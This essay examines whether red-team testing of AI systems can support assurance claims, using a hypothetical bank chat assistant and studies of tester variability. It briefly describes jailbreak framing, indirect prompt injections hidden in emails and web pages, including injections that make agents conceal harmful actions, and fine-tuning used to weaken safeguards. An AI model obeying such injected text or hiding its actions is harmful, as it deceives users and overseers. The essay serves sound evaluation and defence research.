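# How far red-team testing can serve as assurance evidence for AI systems

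## What red-team testing is and what assurance asks of it

In red-team testing, also commonly called "adversarial testing", people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make a system fail. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the testers try to make it produce forbidden content, reveal private data or take a harmful action. Such a test can bear on a system's security, which is its resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts meant to cause harm, or on its safety, which means that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Spring and Bawa take both definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

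Developers, regulators and buyers cite red-team results as evidence that a system is safe or secure, and a US order, since rescinded, required developers to share theirs with the government. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that the tests also calm the fears of the public, governments and investors. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on what the testers did and how well they did it.

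### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from military games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel* in 1812, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

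Computer security took up the idea in a narrower form. By the 1970s US military teams were making authorised attempts to break into shared computers, which security specialists now call penetration testing. Majumdar and colleagues begin their account of red teaming in computing with the red teams that the National Security Agency formed in the 1980s to assess classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Later engagements went beyond technical break-ins. The attackers might send staff a fraudulent email or try the doors of the building, and the client also learned whether its defenders noticed the attack.

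*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, and asked what skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged every organisation developing AI to run red-team exercises and share its methods. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise held up to then. Testers now also attack agents, which are systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current practice as a mix of manual and automated attacks, and says this work is particularly difficult when several agents interact.

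The term "red teaming" has become less precise. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it began as a critical-thinking exercise, which should start before a system is built, and has narrowed to searching finished models for flaws. Spring and Bawa reserve the term for evaluation by third parties, although many AI companies run their own red teams. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at contracting firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk manager described testing in advance to keep the system from outputting harmful content. When a developer says only that it "red-teamed" a model, readers therefore cannot tell which procedure it used.

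### An ordinary exercise

Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers a chat assistant built on a language model rented from a developer. Before anyone attacks the assistant, the bank has to define the scope of the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists four things to settle: the artefact under test, the threat model, the vulnerability to look for, and the criteria for success. The bank chooses to test the whole assistant, with its filters and its access to account records switched on. It considers attacks by fraudsters with an ordinary customer login. It worries most about the assistant giving one customer's details to another, so it plants some dummy accounts and counts an attack as successful if a tester obtains one of their account numbers.

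It then hires four testers for two weeks. They receive a list of things the assistant must not do and prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes a typical exercise in roughly this way. One tester asks outright for another customer's balance and is refused. She rephrases the request, then poses as a branch employee, then breaks the question into pieces that look harmless individually. On the second day she notices that the assistant's refusals change when she mentions a joint account, and she follows that up without a script.

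The testers save their transcripts, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides which attacks succeeded. This is easy with a planted account number, but would be much harder if the judge had to decide whether the assistant had given "harmful advice". The team ranks its findings by severity, and the bank's engineers make repairs. The testers then try again, since a repair can fail or introduce a new vulnerability.

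The people who write the final report largely decide what goes into it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no unified protocol for reporting red-teaming exercises, and several of the case studies and papers it reviewed did not fully report their findings or the resources used. For the bank, three leaks found in an afternoon mean something different from three leaks that four specialists took two weeks to find, and a bare list of leaks would not distinguish them.

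### What the bank needs from the result

The bank's board has to decide whether to launch the assistant, but it did not watch the tests. Assurance means using evidence and argument to give others justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Here the board needs justified confidence that the assistant keeps customers' records apart. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. They ask AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. "A customer with an ordinary login cannot obtain another customer's account number" fits that definition, while "The assistant is safe" barely does.

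An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence. The bank might argue that the assistant can fetch only the records of the customer who has logged in, and that a filter blocks any account number that slips through. The red-team result would then support the argument about the filter, and perhaps the one about access. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the argument and evidence in a safety case have to show that the system is safe enough to run in one particular context.

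That context includes attackers, and a threat model states who they are, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The bank's threat model might include a fraudster with a stolen login, a laptop and a free weekend, but no help from inside. This fraudster could use a jailbreak, an input that gets round the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. A simple example is asking for a money-laundering scheme written as a scene from a crime novel.

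Two more terms describe the quality of the test. Validity is how far the test measures what its users say it measures. If the testers attack the bare language model without the bank's filters, their result has low validity for a claim about the assistant. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same result when repeated. If a second team with the same briefing finds nine leaks where the first found none, reliability is low. (Spring and Bawa apply both words to the software itself, such as whether automated brakes work on a slick road.) A test can have one quality without the other. For example, replaying a fixed list of last year's jailbreaks will give much the same score every time but reveal little about what an inventive fraudster could do.

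### Skill that its holders cannot write down

The tester who followed up the joint account could not have set out her method beforehand, and might struggle to do so afterwards. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic account of this kind of skill, arguing that people know some things they cannot put into words. A cyclist may be entirely wrong about how she keeps her balance and still ride without trouble. The same holds for recognising patterns. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to apply that knowledge only by practising at the bedside. Polanyi also counted testing among his examples. A doctor who taps a patient's chest must use a trained hand and a trained ear together, and interpret the sound in the light of other tests. He granted that studying the separate movements of a skill can help in training,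 but the learner still has to discover how to combine them.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks differ in important ways. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and people could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

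Much red-team skill is probably relational, meaning that testers could write it down but don't. They keep their best prompts to themselves, or never think to mention that they open a new conversation after each refusal. Red-teaming also draws on collective knowledge, which a manual is unlikely to supply, such as knowing that a sentence that looks harmless on paper would read as a threat in a particular community.

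Even relational tacit knowledge can be hard to pass on. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. Anybody who had built one of the simpler type could build another in a few days. Yet no scientist in the study succeeded from written sources alone or by learning from an informant who had not built one.

Tacit skill can still be reliable. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, Q, which is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away. The group reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Other laboratories, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could get no higher than about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust,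 and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how the Glasgow group visited Moscow and then had a Moscow physicist work beside them. They learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs so that they could fit in more runs. Most importantly, they learned patience, because their visitor would make tiny changes for days before he believed a reading. In June 1999 they measured a Q above 10⁸, and one of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

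A poor suspension drains energy from the crystal, so mistakes in this experiment tend to make Q look too low. In its earlier readings, the Glasgow group got the same low value over several runs and used to take this as a sign that the value was right, when it was in fact wrong. Mistakes in red teaming also mostly skew the results in one direction, because a clumsy attack makes a weak system look strong.

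### A steel bar for comparison

A tensile-strength test shows what a settled measurement looks like. An engineer clamps a steel bar in a machine, pulls until it breaks, and divides the greatest force by the bar's original cross-section:

R = F_max / A₀

If the cross-section is 78.5 mm² and the greatest force is 39,250 newtons, the strength is 500 newtons per square millimetre, or 500 megapascals. Published standards fix the shape of the specimen and the speed of the pull, so all laboratories measure the same quantity. The laboratory checks its force gauge against a reference traceable through a chain of calibrations to a national standard. Its certificate gives an uncertainty, say 10 megapascals either way. Laboratories also test samples of the same steel and compare results. The operator needs skill here too, but if the grips slip or the operator is careless, the laboratory's results will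 differ from the others'.

Red teamers have little of this. CSET notes that people have not agreed what it means to "break" a model, so even the quantity being measured is unsettled. Testers seldom have a reference system with known flaws on which to check their methods, though CSET suggests a step in that direction, which is to attack an unguarded version of the same model as well and compare the results. When a report gives a number, it is often an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the testers achieved, which depends on how they counted. On agreement between laboratories, Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results at all. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can each change the outcome significantly.

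Spring and Bawa would object to treating AI as a special case. Ordinary software can also behave erratically. In 1986 a timing fault in a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, led to several deaths, and such faults are notoriously hard to reproduce. No general method can prove in advance every interesting property of a computer program, with or without AI. They conclude that AI testers should build on four decades of software testing. This is good advice about procedure, but it does not give red teamers a unit or a reference, and the bank still has no certificate like the one that comes with the steel.

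### An indicator read as a guarantee

According to CSET, red teaming gives an indicator of a model's potential to fail, "but that indicator is often treated as a guarantee". When a developer announces that it will red-team a model for safety, it means that it will try to find out how safe the model is, but the audience can easily take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET recommends reading the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. A change to the model, its safeguards or the team can change the results.

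Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Earlier work shows that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor CSET argues for abandoning red-teaming, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it a pillar of AI risk assessment while conceding in the same passage that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

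Much still depends on these results. Many leading developers have published frameworks for managing severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues report that, once safeguards are in place, these frameworks commonly require a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk, often informed by red teaming. Red teaming is good at showing that a flaw exists, but here it is used to support claims that no serious flaw remains. The bank's board faces the same difficulty. A planted account number recovered by the testers would show the board that the claim is false. If they recover nothing, the assistant may be sound, or the four testers may have lacked the time or skill to break it, and the board may be unable to tell which.

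## Stating the claim the test is meant to support

The bank's board learns very little if the supplier of its language model says that "the model was red-teamed and found safe", because the board does not know what failure the testers were looking for. According to the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, assurance has to concern failure "in a particular way", so nobody can give assurance of safety in general. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses red teaming as security theatre, in which a developer acknowledges a concern and shows that it is already doing something about it.

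*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes testing that starts from the safety case for a model's safeguards. Testers identify some key assumptions behind the case and look for counterexamples. If they find any, the developer decides whether the case is still adequate or the safeguards need more work. The bank's argument assumes that the assistant can fetch only the logged-in customer's records, so the bank's testers can try to make it fetch another customer's.

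### Four claims about the bank's assistant

The bank's assistant is a simple customer-service agent, since it looks up account records on the customer's behalf. The supplier's sentence could stand for any of four claims about it, given here with invented figures:

- A failure exists. "On 3 March a tester with an ordinary customer login obtained a planted account number from the complete assistant. Her saved messages produced the number again in seven of ten repeats."
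- Defeating the system costs attackers of a stated kind at least so much effort. "A fraudster with one stolen login and no inside help would need at least 40 hours to obtain another customer's account number."
- One system is safer than another. "Under the same attacks, the new assistant gives away planted account numbers less often than the one the bank uses now."
- Failures are rarer than a stated rate. "In ordinary use, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 reveals another customer's details."

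A supplier who writes "found safe" is presumably not claiming that a failure exists. But the engineers may well have repaired failures found earlier in the test, and the board should see those too. The evidence for such a failure is a transcript, the assistant's exact version and settings, and a count of how often the attack works when repeated. Finding the failure took skill, but the claim that it exists no longer depends on that skill once somebody else has repeated the attack.

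A claim about effort depends on the testers far more. They have to resemble the attackers in the claim, work with the same access, and log their hours. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate red-team specifications for different attackers, from persistent non-state groups to highly resourced nation-states. A team standing in for a nation-state would receive insider credentials, access to the building, full knowledge of the system, and network access of the kind that an undisclosed software flaw might give. The specification should also say what to do about weaknesses that the team notices but cannot exploit in the time. If the bank's testers get in after ten hours, the 40-hour claim is false. If they are still outside after 40 hours, the claim gains support only if they were at least as good as the fraudster. (Effort is an old measure. In an experiment that the *Conference Report*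 on a 1996 computer-assurance meeting describes, students took about four hours on average to breach a system.)

To compare two assistants, the bank needs the same testers, goals, time limits and judge for both. The testers' skill then affects the comparison less, because a mediocre team is mediocre against both systems. But if the team has spent a year with the old assistant and knows its weak points, the new one will look safer than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), that paper concludes that testers rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison.

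Comparisons also need more data than claims about a single system. Kaur calculates that testers need roughly 3,700 prompts per system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Showing that a single system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent risk of error, takes only 299 prompts without a failure. A supplier could therefore have good evidence that its model rarely fails but poor evidence that it fails less often than a competitor's.

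A claim about a rate needs many independent trials drawn from the kind of use the claim covers. It must also specify the unit, such as prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the AI company Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

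The wording of a claim about a failure rate affects how much the rate depends on the testers' skill. To estimate the rate "in ordinary use", the bank mostly needs a good sample of ordinary conversations, but the rate "under attack by fraudsters" depends on how well the testers attack. Kaur makes the more general point that a failure rate describes the whole test, not just the model.

### Findings can be checked without the finder's skill

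Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. This asymmetry matters even more when the testers' skill is tacit.

Suppose the bank's tester follows a hunch about joint accounts and recovers a planted account number. Even if she cannot explain the hunch, an engineer with no talent for attack can paste her messages into the same version of the assistant and see whether the number appears. The Glasgow physicists needed a colleague from Moscow beside them to reproduce a high Q, because each measurement required the skill again. An engineer can replay a saved attack without the tester's skill, so her inability to explain how she found it is no reason to doubt the result.

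Checking can be slow, though. Language models vary their answers, so one failed replay proves little. Sometimes the checker also needs to know about the harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a practitioner who noted that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones, and another who said that only professionals could judge a recipe for poison gas. False reports also take time to check. LWN's *Stenberg* recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who created the curl software, closed its scheme for outside reports of security bugs partly because low-quality submissions took so long to debunk. The bank's planted account numbers avoid most of these problems.

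If the four testers recover nothing, the board has no transcript to replay and has to rely on the testers' ability to find what was there. In a test reported by CIP, an open-source project for industrial software, the tester found a version of a remote-login program with a published vulnerability, tried a known attack on it for 30 minutes, and did not get in. The report attributes the failure to the difficulty of the attack, which depends on timing and luck, and states that the result "does not eliminate the presence of the vulnerability". That tester already knew which flaw to look for, whereas a red team that finds nothing in a language model usually has no list of known flaws to check and cannot say which ones it missed.

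The asymmetry is weaker for claims about rates. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant leaks in 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of attempts, and its testers get one leak in 520 independent attempts. That leak disproves any claim that the assistant never leaks. Yet on Kaur's calculation it also favours the lower rate, because an assistant with a 1 per cent leak rate would be expected to leak about five times. No leaks would favour the lower rate even more strongly. The same test result can therefore refute one claim and support another, which is a good reason to settle on the claim before the test.

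Findings can also improve a claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. After the leak through joint accounts, the bank could repair the assistant, or withdraw it from joint-account holders and restrict its claim to everyone else. Herley points out that this kind of correction is limited, because no test could show that the bank does not need the filter, even though testers who get past it show that it is not sufficient.

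### What exactly the testers attacked

"The model was red-teamed" could refer to the bare language model, the model with its safeguards, the whole product, or the product among its users. Results for one do not automatically apply to another. The bare model holds no account records, so a clean result there gives the board no evidence about leaks. A jailbreak of the bare model may not matter if the bank's filter catches the output. In the whole product, a tester might make the record-lookup tool accept another customer's number without jailbreaking the model. Among real users, a branch employee might paste the assistant's answer into an email to the wrong person, which no attack on the software would reveal.

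*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that red teams must attack whole AI systems, and that they often concentrate on the model and ignore easier ways to achieve the same result. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft likewise describes its own red teaming as emulating real attacks on complete systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives an example of an attack that starts outside the chat window: if a developer lets customers train its model further on their own data, an attacker could use this service to weaken the safeguards and then make harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones.

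Penetration testers state their results more modestly. According to guidance on Cybertzar's website, a well-scoped penetration test can give confidence that the tested components follow good configuration practice and have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time of the test. An AI supplier could use almost the same wording, naming the components and the date.

Majumdar and colleagues want a much wider scope. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teams to question each one. At inception the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design it would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much, and during maintenance whether false alarms are hiding real incidents. At retirement it would ask what happens to stored data and to users who have to move elsewhere. Testing the model itself is only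 one of two levels in their scheme. On this view, the bank's two-week exercise came late and covered too little, because nobody had asked whether customers wanted a chat assistant with access to their accounts.

This is a good case for looking more widely, but Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework without testing it, so they cannot show that wider teams find more of the failures that matter. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that their scheme would need organisational changes and tools that do not yet exist.

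A narrow test can be more thorough and easier to repeat than a broad one. Red teaming uses a lot of resources, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* acknowledges, and a team that examines everything will examine most of it superficially. If the bank limits the test to one failure and one kind of attacker, it can repeat the test after every repair and count the results. It can't do that with an objection such as "this product should not exist", even though the objection may be right. The bank would do well to use a broad review to decide which claims it needs, and narrow tests to check them. The danger is that it will present the result of a narrow test as support for a broader claim.

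### How testers' ideas of risk shape the test

The people who write the prompts set the scope of many narrow tests. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and valued coverage, diversity and a high attack success rate. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting inappropriate content and scored models against labels fixed in advance. Teams with these different views could test the same assistant and report quite different findings.

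The ten who reused existing datasets mostly adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One chose mainly prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with their labels. A dataset made from scratch also reflected its makers' views, because the team collected social stigmas to test and kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Reusing a dataset lets researchers compare their results fairly with earlier work, but only on the harms that someone chose to include.

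Nineteen of the 22 practitioners studied only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. This method would have missed the odd behavior around joint accounts that the bank's tester noticed only after two days of changing approaches. The practitioners also rarely asked whom a risk would affect, and none had worked with experts outside computer science specifically on red teaming. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, and the study left out work on security exploits, so it describes the people who build public test sets better than it describes a company's own red team.

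Public test sets still matter to the bank, because a supplier may well have used one. When Kaur compared two popular sets with about 9,000 real queries to chatbots, the test prompts resembled each other roughly three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the test sets differ from real attacks. But a clean score on them cannot support a claim about ordinary customers without further argument. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues started with the application. Before choosing any data, he asked what it was, and whether it served, for example, an insurance company or worked as a "customer agent".

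## How much the result depends on who tests

If the bank's four testers recover two planted account numbers, four other testers might have recovered more, fewer or none. Clients rarely find out, because they seldom pay several testers to do the same job separately. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents do this. The target was a university's computer network, not a language model, which limits how far the results apply to the bank, but all ten professionals attacked it under similar conditions.

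### Ten professionals on one network

The computer science networks of a large research university had about 8,000 machines, some reachable from the internet and others only through the university's private connection. Lin and colleagues gave each professional the same kind of virtual machine, the same instructions and an account with a student's permissions. They paid everyone $2,000, asked for at least ten hours of work and recorded their screens. They then sorted the reports with the university's IT staff.

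Each valid finding earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity. It also earned points for technical complexity, which combines how hard the flaw is to detect (D) with how hard it is to exploit (E):

complexity = D + E, if the tester exploited the flaw

complexity = D − 0.2E, if the tester only confirmed that it was there

A flaw with D = 2 and E = 5 therefore earns 7 points if the tester carries out the attack and 1 point if not. The table lists every tester that found a flaw. P1 to P10 are the professionals. ARTEMIS is an agent system that Lin and colleagues built and ran in two configurations, and Codex and CyAgent are existing agents.

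| Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS (several models) | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 | 7 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 7 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS (GPT-5) | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| P8 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
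| P9 | 6 | 5 | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 6 | 6 | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| P6 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (Claude Sonnet 4) | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent (GPT-5) | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was a duplicate and one was mistaken. ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 filed 11 reports, of which one was a duplicate and four were mistaken. In one kind of error, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server returned "200 OK". The server had in fact sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

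The ten human testers filed 69 valid reports describing 49 different flaws. Eight testers found an unprotected web page that gave control of Windows machines, and six got into a server controller that still accepted the manufacturer's default password. The other 55 reports cover 47 flaws, so most of these had a single finder. Testers P1 and P4 each had 13 valid findings and, judging by the titles, none in common.

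A client who had hired only P1 would have learned of about a quarter of the flaws that the ten professionals found between them, while one who had hired only P7 would have learned of three, with no indication of the other 46. Yet all ten found at least one critical flaw, so any of them could have correctly told the client that an attacker could take over a machine on this network. The choice of tester therefore greatly affected any estimate of how many flaws there were, but not the finding that a serious one existed.

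Even the ranking depends on what the client values. P4 had the highest severity score but ranked behind P1 and P2 because, judging by the scores, P4 exploited only three flaws and confirmed the other ten without exploiting them. A client who wants a repair list might prefer P4, while one who wants to know how far an intruder could get would probably choose P1.

The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had about ten hours over four days, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people are too few for statistical tests, and since each worked only once, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 13 findings and three was due to skill rather than luck. P1 had also explored the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine. The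 agents are harder still to compare fairly, because Lin and colleagues designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying P2's approach. The agents also used models from 2025 that newer ones have overtaken, so their places in the table are probably out of date.

Testers' results also differ when there are far fewer places to look than on 8,000 machines. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand the code of one small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate, and reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

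### Red-teamers of language models

In September 2025 two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a ten-day contest in attacking AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98 per cent of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last one, which had several stages of defence. The choice of tester would hardly have mattered for the first system. If a client had picked four of these players at random to test the last system separately, the chance that all four failed would have been 0.66⁴, or about one in five. In that case, the client would have had a clean report on a system that about a third of the players could break. Some of those who failed may have run out of time or interest, which would matter just as much to the client as a lack of skill.

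The results of larger competitions can also depend heavily on a few people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code for AI agents to read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful instruction and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final reply. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on these results.

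Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only minor changes of wording, and found five groups. The largest group had 63 attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and all 63 came from one person. Three other people each supplied all the attacks in another group. If the person behind the largest group had not entered, someone else might have had the same idea, but the organisers could not have counted on it. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time these widely usable attacks were discovered.

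The ranking of the models was more stable. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers a model faced and how often attacks on it succeeded. They conclude that the differences in robustness reflect the models more than the attention each received. This agrees with the earlier point that a comparison of two systems depends less on the testers' skill than a claim about one system does. But with more than a hundred attackers per model, many differences between individual attackers average out, which is less likely with the bank's four testers.

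A crowd also finds failures that a small team might not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They got every model to violate its policies on every behaviour they targeted. But the bank can't tell from these totals what four people would have found in a fortnight.

### Where testers rely on intuition

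For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals, mostly in Central Europe, about how they choose what to attack. All twelve mentioned experience and eight mentioned intuition. One believed there is "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When Happe and Cito asked further, the testers traced this feeling to things they had done or read before. Some looked for mistakes they had made themselves as programmers. Many went straight to features that developers often get wrong, such as file uploads, or were pleased to find a site written in PHP, a programming language they considered error-prone.

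Happe and Cito point out that when testers find flaws in the places where they look, this confirms their belief that these are the right places, while flaws elsewhere go unnoticed. Testers with different careers will have learned to look in different places, which is probably one reason why the professionals on the university network overlapped so little. How much a tester's intuition can be trusted depends on the conditions in which the tester acquired it.

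Testers also use intuition to fill gaps in what they can see. A tester may send a request that the system should refuse and get back data without knowing whether it is another user's or her own. An error message may mean that she has found a vulnerability, that a filter has blocked her request, or that the program has failed harmlessly. The interviewees could ask the client, but they thought this took too long and did it as little as possible. They guessed instead, and the guess determined what they tried next. A wrong guess early in the test can therefore lead a tester away from a flaw, and the report won't show that this happened.

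Tests usually end when the agreed number of days is up. Network testers who obtained an administrator's password early on noted it and kept attacking until their time ran out. Within that time, testers decide for themselves when to drop a lead. In the university study, participant P2 noticed a directory server that looked less interesting, meant to come back to it and never did, but other participants reported it as vulnerable. One of Happe and Cito's interviewees also found web tests monotonous and lost motivation after three or four days, well before a two-week test would end.

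Testers know about these problems and use checklists, automated scans and second opinions from colleagues to reduce them. But a written method only partly describes what testers do. *A qualitative study of penetration testers and what they can tell us* (2023), based on 24 interviews, found that testers often plan their work using a set method and then improvise.

### Estimating what two testers missed

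When two people test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose tester A finds 12 flaws in the bank's assistant, tester B finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. A found 4 of B's 10 flaws, so she seems to find about 40 per cent of what is there. If her 12 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, the total is 30:

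N = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither found, for a total of 30. With numbers this small, the estimate is very unstable. Three shared flaws instead of four would have given a total of 40, and five would have given 24.

The calculation is right only if every flaw is equally easy to find and one tester finding a flaw doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and both testers tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the assistant has 5 easy flaws, which each tester has an 80 per cent chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, of which A finds 8 on average and B finds 6. On average, A then finds 4 easy and 8 hard flaws, 12 in all, and B finds 4 easy and 6 hard, 10 in all. Both find an average of 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 of the same easy flaws and 60 × (8/60) × (6/60) = 0.8 of the same hard ones,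 4 in all. These are the same numbers as in the first example, but the assistant has 65 flaws instead of 30. The easy flaws increase the overlap, which makes the testers seem far more thorough than they were.

The estimate can be far too low. On the university network, P6 and P7 each had three valid findings and, judging by the titles, shared two. This gives an estimated total of 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 flaws, but the ten professionals together found 49. P1 and P4 apparently shared no findings, so the formula can't give an estimate for them because it would divide by zero.

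The estimate can also be too high. If A tests only the chat window and B only the record-lookup tool, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. Mistaken reports also raise the estimate, since two testers seldom make the same mistake. It is also often unclear what counts as one flaw in a language model. The 63 simulation attacks in the competition could be 63 flaws or one flaw exploited 63 times.

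The bank can still use the method as a warning. If its testers covered the same ground and somebody has checked their findings, an estimate of 12 missed flaws is a good reason to keep testing. An estimate of zero is not reassuring, because two testers who know the same few tricks will also produce it. Planting known flaws is a more direct way to find out what testers miss.

### What to ask about the team

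A reader of a red-team report should first ask how many people tested the system and whether they worked separately. Testers who share notes may achieve more, but the overlap in their findings can't be used to estimate what they missed. If they worked separately, the report should give each person's findings as well as the combined list. The reader should also ask how many hours each tester worked, which leads they dropped, and whether anyone was still finding new flaws near the end. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study reported flaws throughout their time, which suggests that they would have found more with more hours.

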